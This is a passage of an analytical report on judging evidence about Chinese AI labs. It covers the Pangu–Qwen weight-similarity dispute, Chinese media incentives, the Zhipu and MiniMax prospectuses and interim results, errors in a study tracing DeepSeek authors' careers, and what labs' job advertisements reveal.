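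HonestAGI was careless with sources. Its paper lists six names with no employer or university. Three entries in its references, supposedly from different months, have preprint numbers ending in 1234, 1235 and 1236, which suggests that a language model generated them. The paper gives Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust the paper's prose, but the correlation comes from weights that both companies had published, so anyone with the files can recalculate it.

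Later work gives the method some support. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool uses it as the main signal, alongside three others. In a small test, the four signals together identified the right parent for all 13 models and produced no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, compared HonestAGI's method and three others with a new one on a shared benchmark, and only the new one got perfect scores. The new method compares how two models represent the tokens they share, and estimates how likely the match would be if the weights were unrelated. To check that it wasn't just detecting similar training data, Zhang trained four small models from two random starting points on two datasets, and only models with the same starting point matched.

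### What was settled

No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the dispute. A revised version of Zhang's paper, from January 2026, still lists Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin" and says that the method is not designed to make direct accusations. The model's weights were public, so Bin Adil and Aamir overstate the case when they complain, in July 2026, that no neutral party could rerun the numbers. The problem was that no outsider whom both sides trusted had published a check while the press was still covering the story.

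On this evidence, Pangu Pro MoE more likely than not inherited something from Qwen. The scores were high on all four matrices, the method gave the expected result on models with known parents, and Huawei answered with a bare denial. But evidence from a separately trained model of the same shape, or from Huawei's early checkpoints, could still change this conclusion. Even a confirmed match wouldn't show that Huawei's other models were copies or that its chips couldn't train a model from scratch.

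A clean result on such a test would not rule out every kind of borrowing either. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that these tests cannot detect distillation, which copies a model's answers rather than its weights.

### Who pays for Chinese tech reporting

Chinese-language reporting is often the only way to learn what happened inside a lab, and the outlets face different commercial pressures. 36Kr, whose imprint Waves interviewed Liang Wenfeng, earns most of its money from advertising and services for businesses, including the kinds of companies it writes about. Caixin, a business magazine with a strong record of investigations, relies more on paying subscribers. LatePost (晚点), known for scoops about internet companies, doesn't publish its accounts, so readers can't tell how much it depends on advertisers.

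Chinese rules reserve original reporting on politics and public affairs for licensed news organisations, so technology outlets have good reason to avoid covering military customers, smuggled chips and officials' dealings with the labs. In 2021 the internet regulator left Caixin off its list of outlets whose news other sites may republish, which cut its reach without closing it. Companies can also apply pressure by withdrawing advertising, refusing interviews or threatening to sue. Silence in these outlets is therefore not evidence that nothing happened.

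Long podcast interviews give the speaker's own words. Zhang Xiaojun, who used to write for Tencent News, has recorded hours-long conversations with founders and researchers, including Moonshot's Yang Zhilin. Tencent has invested in several of the labs, so her former employer had an interest in how they were seen. A guest can ask for cuts before publication, but listeners can check a quotation against the recording and hear hedges that a written summary might drop.

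WeChat public accounts range from professional newsrooms to individuals. They earn money from advertising, sponsored articles or the owner's other business, and readers often can't tell which. The WeChat article *别再问追没追上* (王零壹, 2026), which the site 虎嗅 republished, discusses the gap between Chinese and American models and is unusually open about its evidence. It ranks downloads and developers' long-term experience above press reports, and puts companies' own tests last. It also warns that comments on the video site Bilibili, private chat groups and companies' internal use are hard to see, so its judgement of Chinese users' views is less certain than its judgement of Reddit or GitHub users' views.

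Much of that article's evidence comes from English-language sites. Even its figure of 155 million weekly users for ByteDance's chatbot comes from Reuters, which got it from a Chinese data firm. An analyst who translated the article and cited it as Chinese confirmation of what Reddit users say would be counting the same evidence twice.

### An engineer on Zhihu

Zhihu is a question-and-answer site that earns money from memberships and advertising. Some engineers at Chinese labs answer technical questions there under their own names. Their employers can ask them to delete an answer, and the engineers know that managers and recruits will read what they write.

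In July 2025, within days of Kimi K2's release, the Moonshot engineer Liu Shaowei explained on Zhihu why the model looked so much like DeepSeek-V3. He wrote that Moonshot had tried many other designs and none had clearly beaten V3's, so it kept the basic structure. It raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads, the units that run attention in parallel, from 128 to 64. Anyone could confirm these numbers in the files released with the model, but the files didn't include the reasons for them.

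Moonshot's technical report, released later that month, supported his account. Moonshot reported that doubling the number of attention heads improved the model only slightly but raised the computation needed to run it on very long texts by 83 percent. Zhang's test later found no significant relationship between the weights of V3 and K2. Moonshot had borrowed a published design but trained its own weights, while Huawei's accusers said Huawei had not trained its own.

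### Saving and checking anonymous posts

When a post disappears, the reason is worth recording. WeChat replaces a missing article with a notice, which may say that the author deleted it, that it broke the rules or that someone complained it infringed their rights. WeChat authors can change only a few characters after publication, but Zhihu users can rewrite an answer completely, so the date of its last edit matters.

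GitHub is outside the direct reach of Chinese censors, but account owners can delete anything in their accounts. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from the site, and The Decoder found it on the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages. The Pangu essay survived on a mirror of GitHub, where a proposed edit to replace all 93 lines with one displays the lines it would delete.

A researcher should save a post on the day it appears, in at least two places, with its images, address, account name and time. China Digital Times, a site based in California, also collects posts that censors have removed. Copies help establish what the original said. For instance, the opening of the forum's copy of the Pangu essay matches the text on the mirror. But additional copies don't corroborate the essay's claims, because they all repeat the same account.

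The essay's writer tried to prove their identity with details of life at the lab. They named managers, described teams numbered like army columns, and recalled compulsory stays in Suzhou, where Saturday was a working day and the afternoon tea once included crayfish. Colleagues could recognise these details, and a reporter could check them by asking several people separately. If the details are accurate, the writer probably worked at the lab or knew someone who did, but that doesn't show that the writer saw anyone copy a model.

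The essay's agreement with HonestAGI's paper is also weak support, because the accusation was already public when the essay appeared. An analyst should look for a claim that the writer could not have read elsewhere and that others can test, such as one about a different model whose weights are available.

### Grading the sources

The grades below depend on whether outsiders can identify who made a claim and test it. They apply to individual claims rather than to sources, because a reliable reporter may repeat a rumour and an anonymous group may calculate something correctly.

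| Source | Who outsiders can identify | What they can test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named engineer on Zhihu, about a released model | The writer and employer | Design details, against the weights and later papers | Strong |
| Unknown group's analysis of public weights | Nobody with a known record | The whole calculation, but no claim about motives | Strong once someone repeats it |
| Recorded podcast interview | Speaker and host | The exact words, and later the company's actions | Strong on what the speaker said, fair on whether it is true |
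| Reported journalism | Reporter and outlet, often not their sources | Company records and other outlets' independent reporting | Fair |
| Commentary on a WeChat account | The account, sometimes its owner | The sources it cites | Weak without those sources |
| Unsigned insider essay | Nobody | Names, dates and any claim about public files | A lead to follow up |

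## The Zhipu and MiniMax prospectuses and other company filings

A prospectus, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the public, carries more accountability than an anonymous essay because the directors who approve it can go to prison if it is false. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day apart in January 2026, and their prospectuses gave outsiders audited accounts of two Chinese labs whose main business is building models. Zhipu raised $552 million, according to a commentary carried by Stockopedia, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that MiniMax was seeking up to $540 million.

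### What a Hong Kong prospectus must disclose

A Hong Kong prospectus normally contains three years of audited accounts. The company must also describe its largest customers and suppliers, its controlling shareholders, its lawsuits, its main risks and how it plans to use the money it raises. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed under Chapter 18C of the listing rules, a route for technology companies that can't pass the usual profit or revenue tests. Both therefore reported how fast they were using up cash.

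Untrue statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences, whereas a founder who exaggerates in a magazine interview risks little more than embarrassment. Directors and others who authorise a prospectus may have to compensate investors for an untrue statement. They also risk up to three years in prison unless they had good reason to believe it was true. The investment banks sponsoring the listing must check the company's claims, and the regulator can fine them if they don't. MiniMax's sponsors, for example, interviewed some of its suppliers before accepting its statement about export controls.

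Some parts of these filings are less reliable than others. Accountants audit the financial figures but not the quality of the models. Market rankings come from consultants hired for the listing. Zhipu's consultant ranked it second in China by 2024 revenue, with 6.6 percent of the market. The half-year results that both companies published in August 2026 are unaudited, though a listed company that knowingly publishes false results still breaks the law.

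### What the companies reported

The table compares the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 figures come from MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and two articles on the results, *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026) and *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026). Zhipu reports in yuan and MiniMax in US dollars. The adjusted loss excludes listing costs, share-based pay, and changes in the book value of investors' special shares.

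| | Zhipu 2025 (million yuan) | Zhipu 2026 (million yuan) | MiniMax 2025 (million dollars) | MiniMax 2026 (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 | 30 | 117 |
| Reported loss | 2,358 | 2,072 | 402 | 358 |
| Adjusted loss | 1,752 | 1,964 | 139 | 293 |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 | 124 | 297 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 26% | 12% | 18% |

In early 2025 Zhipu earned 85 percent of its revenue by installing models on customers' own servers, and its five largest customers provided 40 percent of its total revenue. Customers outside mainland China, most of them in Southeast Asia, accounted for 12 percent of the installation revenue. A year later, 86.5 percent of Zhipu's revenue came from its API, through which customers send requests to a model from their own software and pay by use.

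Two reports of those results give different figures for the fall in revenue from the old installation business. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) puts it at 20.5 percent, and 李 puts it at 54.6 percent. 李's figure covers only general-purpose models, while Huxiu's apparently also includes the AI agents that Zhipu builds for companies, which brought in four times as much as a year earlier.

In its draft prospectus, MiniMax reports that its consumer apps provided 71 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters, provided 35 percent of the company's revenue, and more than half of Talkie's revenue came from advertising. MiniMax's five largest customers provided 22 percent of its revenue. Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026) reports that business customers and developers had overtaken the apps by the first half of 2026,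 with 63.4 percent of revenue. The share of revenue from outside mainland China fell from 72 to 61 percent over the year because sales at home grew faster.

Spending on computing is harder to isolate. Zhipu paid 36 million yuan for computing to serve customers in the first half of 2025, but it counts computing for training under research. Its total cost of sales rose from 95 million yuan in that half to 702 million yuan a year later, mainly because of computing fees. MiniMax says its research spending goes mainly to cloud services for training. In the first nine months of 2025, it bought $143.6 million of goods and services from its five largest suppliers, which were mainly cloud companies. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, that would rent about 11,000 chips around the clock throughout those nine months. This is only a rough guide to MiniMax's compute, because some of the money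 went to serving users and the actual rental price is unknown.

Before the listing, Tang Jie and four other people held 33 percent of Zhipu together with three entities, and all eight had agreed to act together. Yan Junjie holds MiniMax shares that carry ten votes each. Alibaba is also a large shareholder in MiniMax, so MiniMax has to publish limits on what it sells to Alibaba through its API. The original limit for 2026 was about $0.65 million, which suggests that Alibaba was a minor customer.

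Zhipu had 8.9 billion yuan available at the end of October 2025, and MiniMax had $1.05 billion at the end of September. Both sums include short-term investments and unused bank credit. MiniMax expected to use $27.9 million a month in 2025, and at that rate its money would have lasted about three years, but by early 2026 its research alone cost $49 million a month. Zhipu's figure of 327 million yuan a month isn't comparable with MiniMax's, because Zhipu counts money it puts into wealth-management products as cash used. Zhipu raised another HK$31.4 billion in July 2026 by selling new shares.

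### MiniMax's loss and its preferred shares

MiniMax reported a loss of $512.0 million for the first nine months of 2025, but most of it involved no spending. Before the listing, investors held preferred shares, which they could convert into ordinary shares or, in some circumstances, require the company to buy back. Accounting rules treat such shares as debt. When the company's value rises, so does the debt, and the company must record the increase as a loss.

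| First nine months of 2025 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Reported loss | 512.0 |
| Less increase in the value of preferred shares and similar debts | 313.5 |
| Less pay in the form of shares | 8.6 |
| Less listing costs | 3.7 |
| Adjusted loss | 186.3 |

The change in book value thus made up 61 percent of the loss. MiniMax blacked out the listing costs in the draft, but readers can calculate them by subtraction. Compared with the same months of 2024, the reported loss grew by 68 percent and the adjusted loss by 9 percent. The effect was even stronger in the last three months of 2025, when the amount by which MiniMax's debts exceeded its assets rose from $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion, while its adjusted loss was about $65 million.

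English-language reports of the prospectus listed these book losses among the causes of the company's losses, but two of them badly misstated the 2023 loss. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* reported that the annual loss had widened to $465 million in 2024 from $1.5 million the year before. The 2023 loss was $269.2 million. The wrong number probably came from the next column of the same table, which gives the 2024 loss as 1,524.2 percent of revenue. Misread as thousands of dollars, that figure becomes $1.5 million. TMTPost (2025) published the same number in very similar wording, so checking one article against the other would have seemed to confirm the error. The wrong number implies that the loss grew about three-hundredfold, while the adjusted loss grew from $89 million to $244 million.

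After the listing, the misreading went the other way. The preferred shares turned into ordinary shares in January 2026, so the large book losses stopped. That August, Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026) reported a smaller loss. The reported loss had shrunk by 11 percent, but the adjusted loss had more than doubled, as 卜 pointed out in another headline. Zhipu's reported loss also fell, by 12 percent, while its adjusted loss rose by 12 percent.

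The adjusted figure is better for judging how much a lab spends, but companies define it themselves. It leaves out pay in shares, which dilutes existing shareholders even though it uses no cash. Zhipu's pay in shares came to 159 million yuan in the first half of 2025. Analysts who want to avoid relying on companies' definitions can look at research spending and cash flow instead.

### What the filings corrected

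According to their prospectuses, Zhipu spent 2.2 billion yuan (about $300 million) on research and development in 2024 and MiniMax spent $189 million, even though neither had the best model in China. These figures made it very hard to maintain the belief, popular after DeepSeek published its $5.6 million figure, that a Chinese lab could compete for a few million dollars. They are not direct evidence of DeepSeek's spending, but they make Interconnects' guess that DeepSeek cost $500 million a year to run look much more plausible than the low cost reported in headlines.

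Zhipu's prospectus also ranks Chinese developers by their revenue from language models, and the order differs from what foreign coverage would suggest. It identifies the other companies only by letter, but their founding years and stock exchanges fit iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, in first place and Alibaba in third, followed by SenseTime and Baidu. The whole Chinese market was worth only 5.3 billion yuan in 2024. Because the ranking measures sales, it could omit a very capable lab that gave its models away.

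Financial accounts go out of date quickly in this industry. The January commentary on Stockopedia described Zhipu as a supplier to Chinese enterprises and listed immature business models among the industry's problems, which matched the prospectus. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan, according to Quartr's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company H2 2025 earnings summary* (2026), and its API alone brought in more than that in the first half of 2026. The company had found a business in selling access to models that write code, which barely appeared in the prospectus. The commentary's warning about losses has held up better, since Zhipu still spends more than twice its revenue on research.

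Companies try to make up for the delay with newer but less reliable figures. On its results call in August, Zhipu said its annual recurring revenue (ARR) had reached $1.6 billion, which Huxiu explains is its August revenue multiplied by twelve. That implies August revenue of about $133 million, or 900 million yuan, nearly as much as in the whole first half. MiniMax reported ARR of over $800 million for the same month, and Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) warned readers that this was not the same as revenue in the accounts.

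Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) puts Zhipu's half-year revenue of 954 million yuan, up 400%, beside its August ARR of $1.6 billion. A foreign reader could easily compare the ARR with an American lab's annual sales, though it projects a full year from one month's revenue. The growth is probably real, but customers who pay by use can leave whenever a better model appears. If August's level lasted, Zhipu would take in about 5.4 billion yuan in the second half of 2026, and its next annual accounts will show whether it did.

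### Chip supply and the Entity List

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to sell companies on the list goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Zhipu told investors that being on the list had done it no material harm, because it had not relied on any such items between 2022 and mid-2025.

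This statement is stronger evidence than the same claim in an interview, but it covers less than it seems to. Zhipu also warned that it depended on other companies for computing resources. A lab that rents computing power doesn't buy the chips itself, so outsiders can't conclude from the statement that no Nvidia hardware was involved. The board also had to judge what counted as material harm while the company was trying to sell shares. Zhipu limited its forecast to the near future and assumed that the US government would not tighten the rules.

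MiniMax likewise reported no material impact from export controls. It used some American service providers for its international business and said it could replace them at similar quality and price. About a year later, Yan Junjie blamed a shortage of computing power for the weaknesses of the M4 model. This does not necessarily contradict the prospectus, because conditions may have changed and chips can be scarce for reasons other than US rules. But anyone who read the prospectus as proof that MiniMax had enough compute would have been wrong by late 2026.

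Risk factors are generally weak evidence because lawyers write them to protect the company. A company can be sued for leaving out a danger that later materialises, but it risks almost nothing by including an unnecessary warning. Every AI company therefore warns that its suppliers might fail it and that trade policy might change, whether or not it expects trouble. Details that a lawyer couldn't copy from another prospectus deserve more attention. For example, MiniMax calculated that a copyright suit by Disney and other film studios could cost it at most $75 million in statutory damages, based on about 500 works at $150,000 each. It gave no comparable estimate of what losing access to chips would cost.

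Favorable claims about chips need the same caution. In its results for 2025, published under the name Knowledge Atlas, Zhipu wrote that its models ran on domestic chips with an efficiency "comparable to that of international top-tier chips". It didn't name the foreign chips in that statement or define efficiency. Its cost per token later fell by about 80 percent in the first half of 2026. That figure is more informative, and it is consistent with the rise in the API's gross margin from slightly below zero to 24.6 percent. But Zhipu also doubled its average price over the same period, so the margin can't show how much of the improvement came from the chips.

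### Company registries and the register of AI services

Most Chinese labs have no prospectus, so analysts turn to the state company registry, run by the State Administration for Market Regulation. Commercial services such as Qichacha and Tianyancha copy its records, link them to court cases and patents, and chart who owns each company. Foreigners can't always access these records.

The registry shows that a company exists, who its legal representative is and when its shareholders changed. A company's registered capital is easy to misread. It is the amount shareholders have promised to contribute as share capital, and it can be far below what investors paid because companies book most of the price of new shares separately. That is why the registry showed the new investors' stake in DeepSeek's second round but not the price. Registered capital also doesn't show how much money the company has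 left.

An analyst who relied on a Tianyancha diagram could also identify a company's owners correctly and still misjudge who controls it. The registry would not show the agreement that binds Zhipu's founders to act together, and for joint-stock companies like Zhipu it records only the founding shareholders. MiniMax's parent company is in the Cayman Islands, so a search of its Chinese subsidiaries would not show the trust through which Yan holds part of his stake, or his shares that carry ten votes each.

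The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes a list of registered generative AI services, with the company, province and date for each. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register services that could influence public opinion and submit a security assessment, which covers training data and how the model handles forbidden topics. The list shows that a company had permission to operate, and roughly when, but it doesn't rank the models by ability.

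Counting the entries is a bad way to measure Chinese AI. The list had about 300 services by the end of 2024, but many were narrow tools rather than rivals to OpenAI. A missing entry is also weak evidence that a lab has fallen behind, because a company can train a model for its own use, or offer it only abroad, without registering it.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek has published no prospectus and has reportedly postponed its listing. Outsiders know what Zhipu spent on research to the nearest thousand yuan, but Cunningham had to start from an unconfirmed transcript to estimate what DeepSeek could do with its chips. A prospectus would give DeepSeek's research budget, cash, largest suppliers and voting arrangements. It might still omit the number of chips, which the listing rules don't specifically require.

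Wu and Singh report in *China's Zhipu AI plans to apply for Shanghai's Sci-Tech Board listing* that Zhipu plans a second listing in Shanghai. That listing would require another prospectus under mainland rules. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot was discussing a funding round at a $50 billion valuation, ahead of a possible listing. By early December 2026, neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek was known to have published a prospectus. But Hong Kong has let specialist technology companies file drafts confidentially since May 2025, so either company could already have applied there.

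## DeepSeek's author lists and Chinese labs' job advertisements

DeepSeek publishes no financial accounts, but its papers name the people who worked on each model. Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston, a master's student, used those names to work out where DeepSeek's staff had studied and worked. Their report, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, came out in April 2025 and covered five papers, from DeepSeek's first language model to R1. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

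| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Chinese institutions only | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Zegart and Johnston concluded that the United States can't assume it will attract and keep the best researchers. They argued that export controls and spending on computing would not solve this, and that the country should compete harder for foreign talent and improve science teaching in its schools. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, repeated the advice. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DeepSeek's sudden rise "came from homegrown researchers", which treats a count of where people worked as an explanation for the company's success.

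### From a name to a career

Zegart and Johnston collected every name on the five papers and looked each one up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research that uses software to group papers into author profiles. They found profiles for 211 of the 223 authors. Ten of those profiles had no institutions, which left 201. For each remaining author, they arranged the institutions linked to that person's publications by year into a path such as China, United States, China.

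The second step is the weak one because DeepSeek's papers give names in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, and different Chinese names often have the same pinyin. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 81,177 distinct names in Chinese characters on 65,241 physics papers, but only 68,601 in pinyin. Even in characters, about 87 percent of China's population shares 100 family names.

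OpenAlex sometimes combines people with the same pinyin name into one profile. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) mentions a profile for Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, found three unrelated sets of institutions under the name Zhiguo Zhang, probably belonging to three people. Matching can be improved by comparing co-authors, institutions, citations and subject matter. She and colleagues used this method and did almost as well with pinyin as with characters, though they checked only 80 pairs of names by hand.

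The Hoover study appears to contain several false matches. It describes Minghua Zhang, with more than a decade at Stony Brook University in New York, as one of the most influential people in the DeepSeek group. According to his Stony Brook staff profile, *Minghua Zhang*, he is a dean who joined the university in 1988 and builds numerical models of the climate. He is very unlikely to have also worked on DeepSeek's language models.

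The study also describes Liang Wenfeng as moving back and forth between China and the United States. According to Tech Buzz China's *LIANG Wenfeng (梁文锋)* (2026), he earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and is the only head of a major Chinese AI company with no background in an American lab.

Other cases come from College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, which is based on a manual search for the personal pages and online profiles of DeepSeek's main contributors. According to the Hoover study, Zhenda Xie spent eight years at UCLA and Optica, a professional society for optics, and Peiyi Wang went to Boston College and stayed in the United States. College Towns found that Xie had studied at two Chinese universities and that Wang had a doctorate from Peking University. Someone with a Chinese degree could also have spent time in the United States, but eight years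 there would be hard to fit around Xie's studies in China.

The study's list of American institutions oddly includes Pfizer, Amgen, a fuel-cell company and Boston Children's Hospital. The study also places 30 of the 201 people in its sample outside China in 2025, which is surprising because all of them had recently written a paper for a company in Hangzhou. Some may have been interns or former employees, but 30 is a large number to explain that way.

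False matches can change the results considerably. Suppose that 20 of the 49 authors listed with US ties were confused with namesakes and never left China. The share with US ties then falls from 24 percent to 14 percent (29 of 201), and the share with purely Chinese careers rises from 55 percent to 65 percent (131 of 201).

Merged profiles mostly lower the count of home-trained staff. An engineer who has never left China stops counting as home-trained once a foreign namesake's papers enter the profile, while an engineer who studied in America still counts as US-linked after a merger with somebody in Wuhan. Split profiles have the opposite effect, because a person's American papers may end up in a second profile that nobody checks. Zhao and Chen found that 87 of 900 Chinese scholars had more than one OpenAlex profile. But nearly all the errors that can be checked in the Hoover study add foreign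 experience, so the true share of home-trained staff is probably higher than 55 percent. The study's best-known finding therefore still holds, but its claims about America's part in training DeepSeek's people seem unreliable.

The 2026 update has the same problem. In 2025, 31 people had worked on all five papers, and 14 of them had purely Chinese records. In the update, 31 people had worked on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people, yet only ten now have purely Chinese records. A change in the catalogue is a more likely explanation than several of them taking posts abroad within a year.

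### Who is on an author list

DeepSeek credits many people who aren't researchers in the usual sense. Of the 197 people on the V3 paper, 148 worked only in research and engineering, 30 annotated data, 17 were in business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. So about a quarter of the people in a researcher count based on that paper may be lawyers, managers or annotators. Removing all the annotators would not fix the count, since Liang told investors in 2026 that about half of his core researchers were labelling data.

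The order of the names doesn't show who led the project either, because the V3 paper lists people alphabetically by first name within each role. The R1 paper is more useful because it separates 18 core contributors from the rest. College Towns could trace the education of 12 of these 18, and all 12 had studied in China, counting one with a doctorate from Hong Kong. This fits Liang's statement to Waves in 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. People who had studied abroad did work on other DeepSeek models, however. The paper on DeepSeek-VL2, a model that handles images, lists an author who had a doctorate from the University of Texas. Zegart and Johnston left that paper out and wrote that the five they studied were all the research DeepSeek had openly published.

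Author lists also include people who have left the lab. College Towns names six contributors to R1 who had left before the paper appeared. One was Fuli Luo, whom Zegart and Johnston count in their "Key Team" of 31.

People who publish little are the hardest to place. The 2025 study has no affiliations for 22 of the 223 authors. If all 22 had spent their careers in China, the home-trained share of the whole group would be 60 percent, and if none had, it would be just under 50 percent. The update lacks affiliations for 85 of 356 authors, and the same calculation gives a range of 41 to 65 percent. The drop from 55 to 54 percent between the two studies therefore isn't evidence of a real change. Neither calculation includes staff whom DeepSeek never credits on a paper.

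Citation counts have similar weaknesses. Zegart and Johnston used them to dispute the popular story that DeepSeek relied on inexperienced people. DeepSeek's authors had a median of 249 citations, against 338 for those listed on OpenAI's o1 system card, which suggests that the two groups were fairly close. But mistaking a recent graduate for a senior researcher with the same name can add thousands of citations to the graduate's count. Such errors distort averages more than medians, and the averages for authors with American experience are the least trustworthy.

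### Would restrictions on talent have stopped DeepSeek?

If most of DeepSeek's staff never studied in the United States, barring Chinese students from American universities would not have stopped most of those employees from building V3 and R1. This probably holds even after correcting for the false matches.

The strongest reply is that a few people can have a disproportionate influence. Someone who has seen how a leading lab chooses its experiments can teach a hundred colleagues who have never left Hangzhou. An opinion article in The Stanford Review, a student publication, argues that many of China's leading AI researchers earned doctorates at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon and then took the "tacit art" of research home.

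That may be true of China as a whole, but the evidence for it at DeepSeek is poor. Zegart and Johnston found that the authors with US ties were the most cited, and that the nine who had spent five or more years in the US averaged 4,541 citations. Those nine include the Minghua Zhang of Stony Brook and the Zhenda Xie of the optics society. Mistakenly matching senior scientists to names on DeepSeek's author lists would produce the same link between American experience and academic success.

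American influence also reached DeepSeek through Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing. A count of moves abroad can miss this influence. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, did a joint doctorate with the laboratory, and Xie was an intern there. Tighter student visas would not have affected either of them. College Towns also looked for American training among the professors who had taught DeepSeek's staff, and found that most of the few it could identify had studied in China.

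Zegart and Johnston recommend attracting people rather than shutting them out, partly on the grounds that America fails to keep those it trains. Their sample can't support that claim, because it includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's models. A Chinese graduate of Stanford who joined OpenAI would not be in it. In an online summary, they say that nearly 70 percent of the US-linked authors now work in China, but one would expect a figure close to 100 percent for employees of a Hangzhou company, whatever other Chinese graduates do. To measure how many people America keeps, a researcher would have to start with Chinese students at American universities and follow them after they graduate.

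The author lists show that China can train enough people at home to staff a leading lab, but not how many of those people would have moved to America for a better offer, or how much worse DeepSeek would have done without the few who had been there.

### What the labs advertise for

Job advertisements show what kinds of people a lab wants to hire. Ho and two colleagues at Epoch AI collected 1,604 of them from the careers sites of DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba, and based their counts on a snapshot taken on 23 June 2026. Only 47 were DeepSeek's, so averages across the whole set mainly describe the other companies.

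ByteDance advertised for an engineer to use Nvidia's CUDA software to speed up its main system for running language models. Ho calls this a "smoking gun" for the use of Nvidia chips, and it's hard to think of another reason to hire such a person. In another advertisement, ByteDance favoured candidates who knew chips from Huawei or Cambricon, a Chinese chipmaker. Zhipu told applicants that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips. That model has 16 billion parameters, probably a tenth to a hundredth the size of the company's largest.

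Ho's best guess from this evidence is that Chinese labs often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them to pre-train large ones. The advertisements don't include chip counts, and Ho found nothing in them about renting compute abroad, so they aren't enough to determine how often labs do either. A DeepSeek posting for a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia is consistent with press reports of a site there but doesn't show which chips the site contains.

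The postings also suggest different research priorities. Alibaba and ByteDance were recruiting for robotics and wearable devices, and Alibaba also for voice assistants in cars. Moonshot and DeepSeek focused more on language models. DeepSeek had no openings in image or video generation, which is consistent with what Liang told investors about staying out of video. The advertisements are useful here because they are a separate source, and the company has a reason to keep them accurate, since misleading ones would attract the wrong applicants.

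But a missing advertisement is weak evidence that a lab isn't working on something. Ho found no MiniMax postings for coding models or coding agents, even though MiniMax had been marketing its M2 model for that work since October 2025. The team may have been full. Labs can also fill senior posts through personal contacts, advertise one vacancy for ten hires, or leave an old notice online after dropping a project.

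The explanation for an advertisement can also go out of date, even if the advertisement is accurate. Zhipu was advertising for business-to-business salespeople, and Ho connected this with its 2025 revenue, 73.7 percent of which came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. Two months later, the company's half-year results showed that the API had become its main business.

Chinese and American labs' job postings differ most clearly in the experience they require. Chinese postings required an average of at least 1.6 years, and American ones 5.5. Part of the gap depends on how one counts campus recruitment and advertisements that give no figure, but a difference remains among postings that give one, where the Chinese average is 3.4 years. This is compatible with Zegart and Johnston's finding that DeepSeek's authors were well published, because a new graduate of a good doctoral programme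 can have many citations and no work experience.

### The people being traced

Tracing authors can hurt people who have nothing to do with DeepSeek. The Hoover study names a New York climate scientist as an important contributor to a Chinese AI company, at a time when some public universities in Texas require Chinese American staff to report family trips to China, according to a Yale professor quoted by College Towns. Researchers can reduce the risk by checking a person's own web page before printing a name, or by publishing only totals. Names in Chinese characters would also help, but they are often only in Chinese databases that foreigners can't always use.

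People who work at the labs face pressure from their own government. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May, citing unnamed sources, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) repeated the report but said Reuters could not immediately verify it. In September the Taiwanese site Newtalk relayed another Bloomberg report that some spouses and children now needed approval too, even for short trips. The requirement was not a complete ban, and Bloomberg didn't know whether it applied to every family.

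The published rules are easier to confirm. Since 15 September 2026, China has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they break its technology export rules, as AFP reported in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). These reports don't connect the restrictions to foreign studies of author lists, and DeepSeek still named its authors in the V4 paper, published in April 2026. But the restrictions will make later such studies harder to interpret, because a researcher who stays in China may have had no choice.

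## Chinese databases and reporting closed to foreigners

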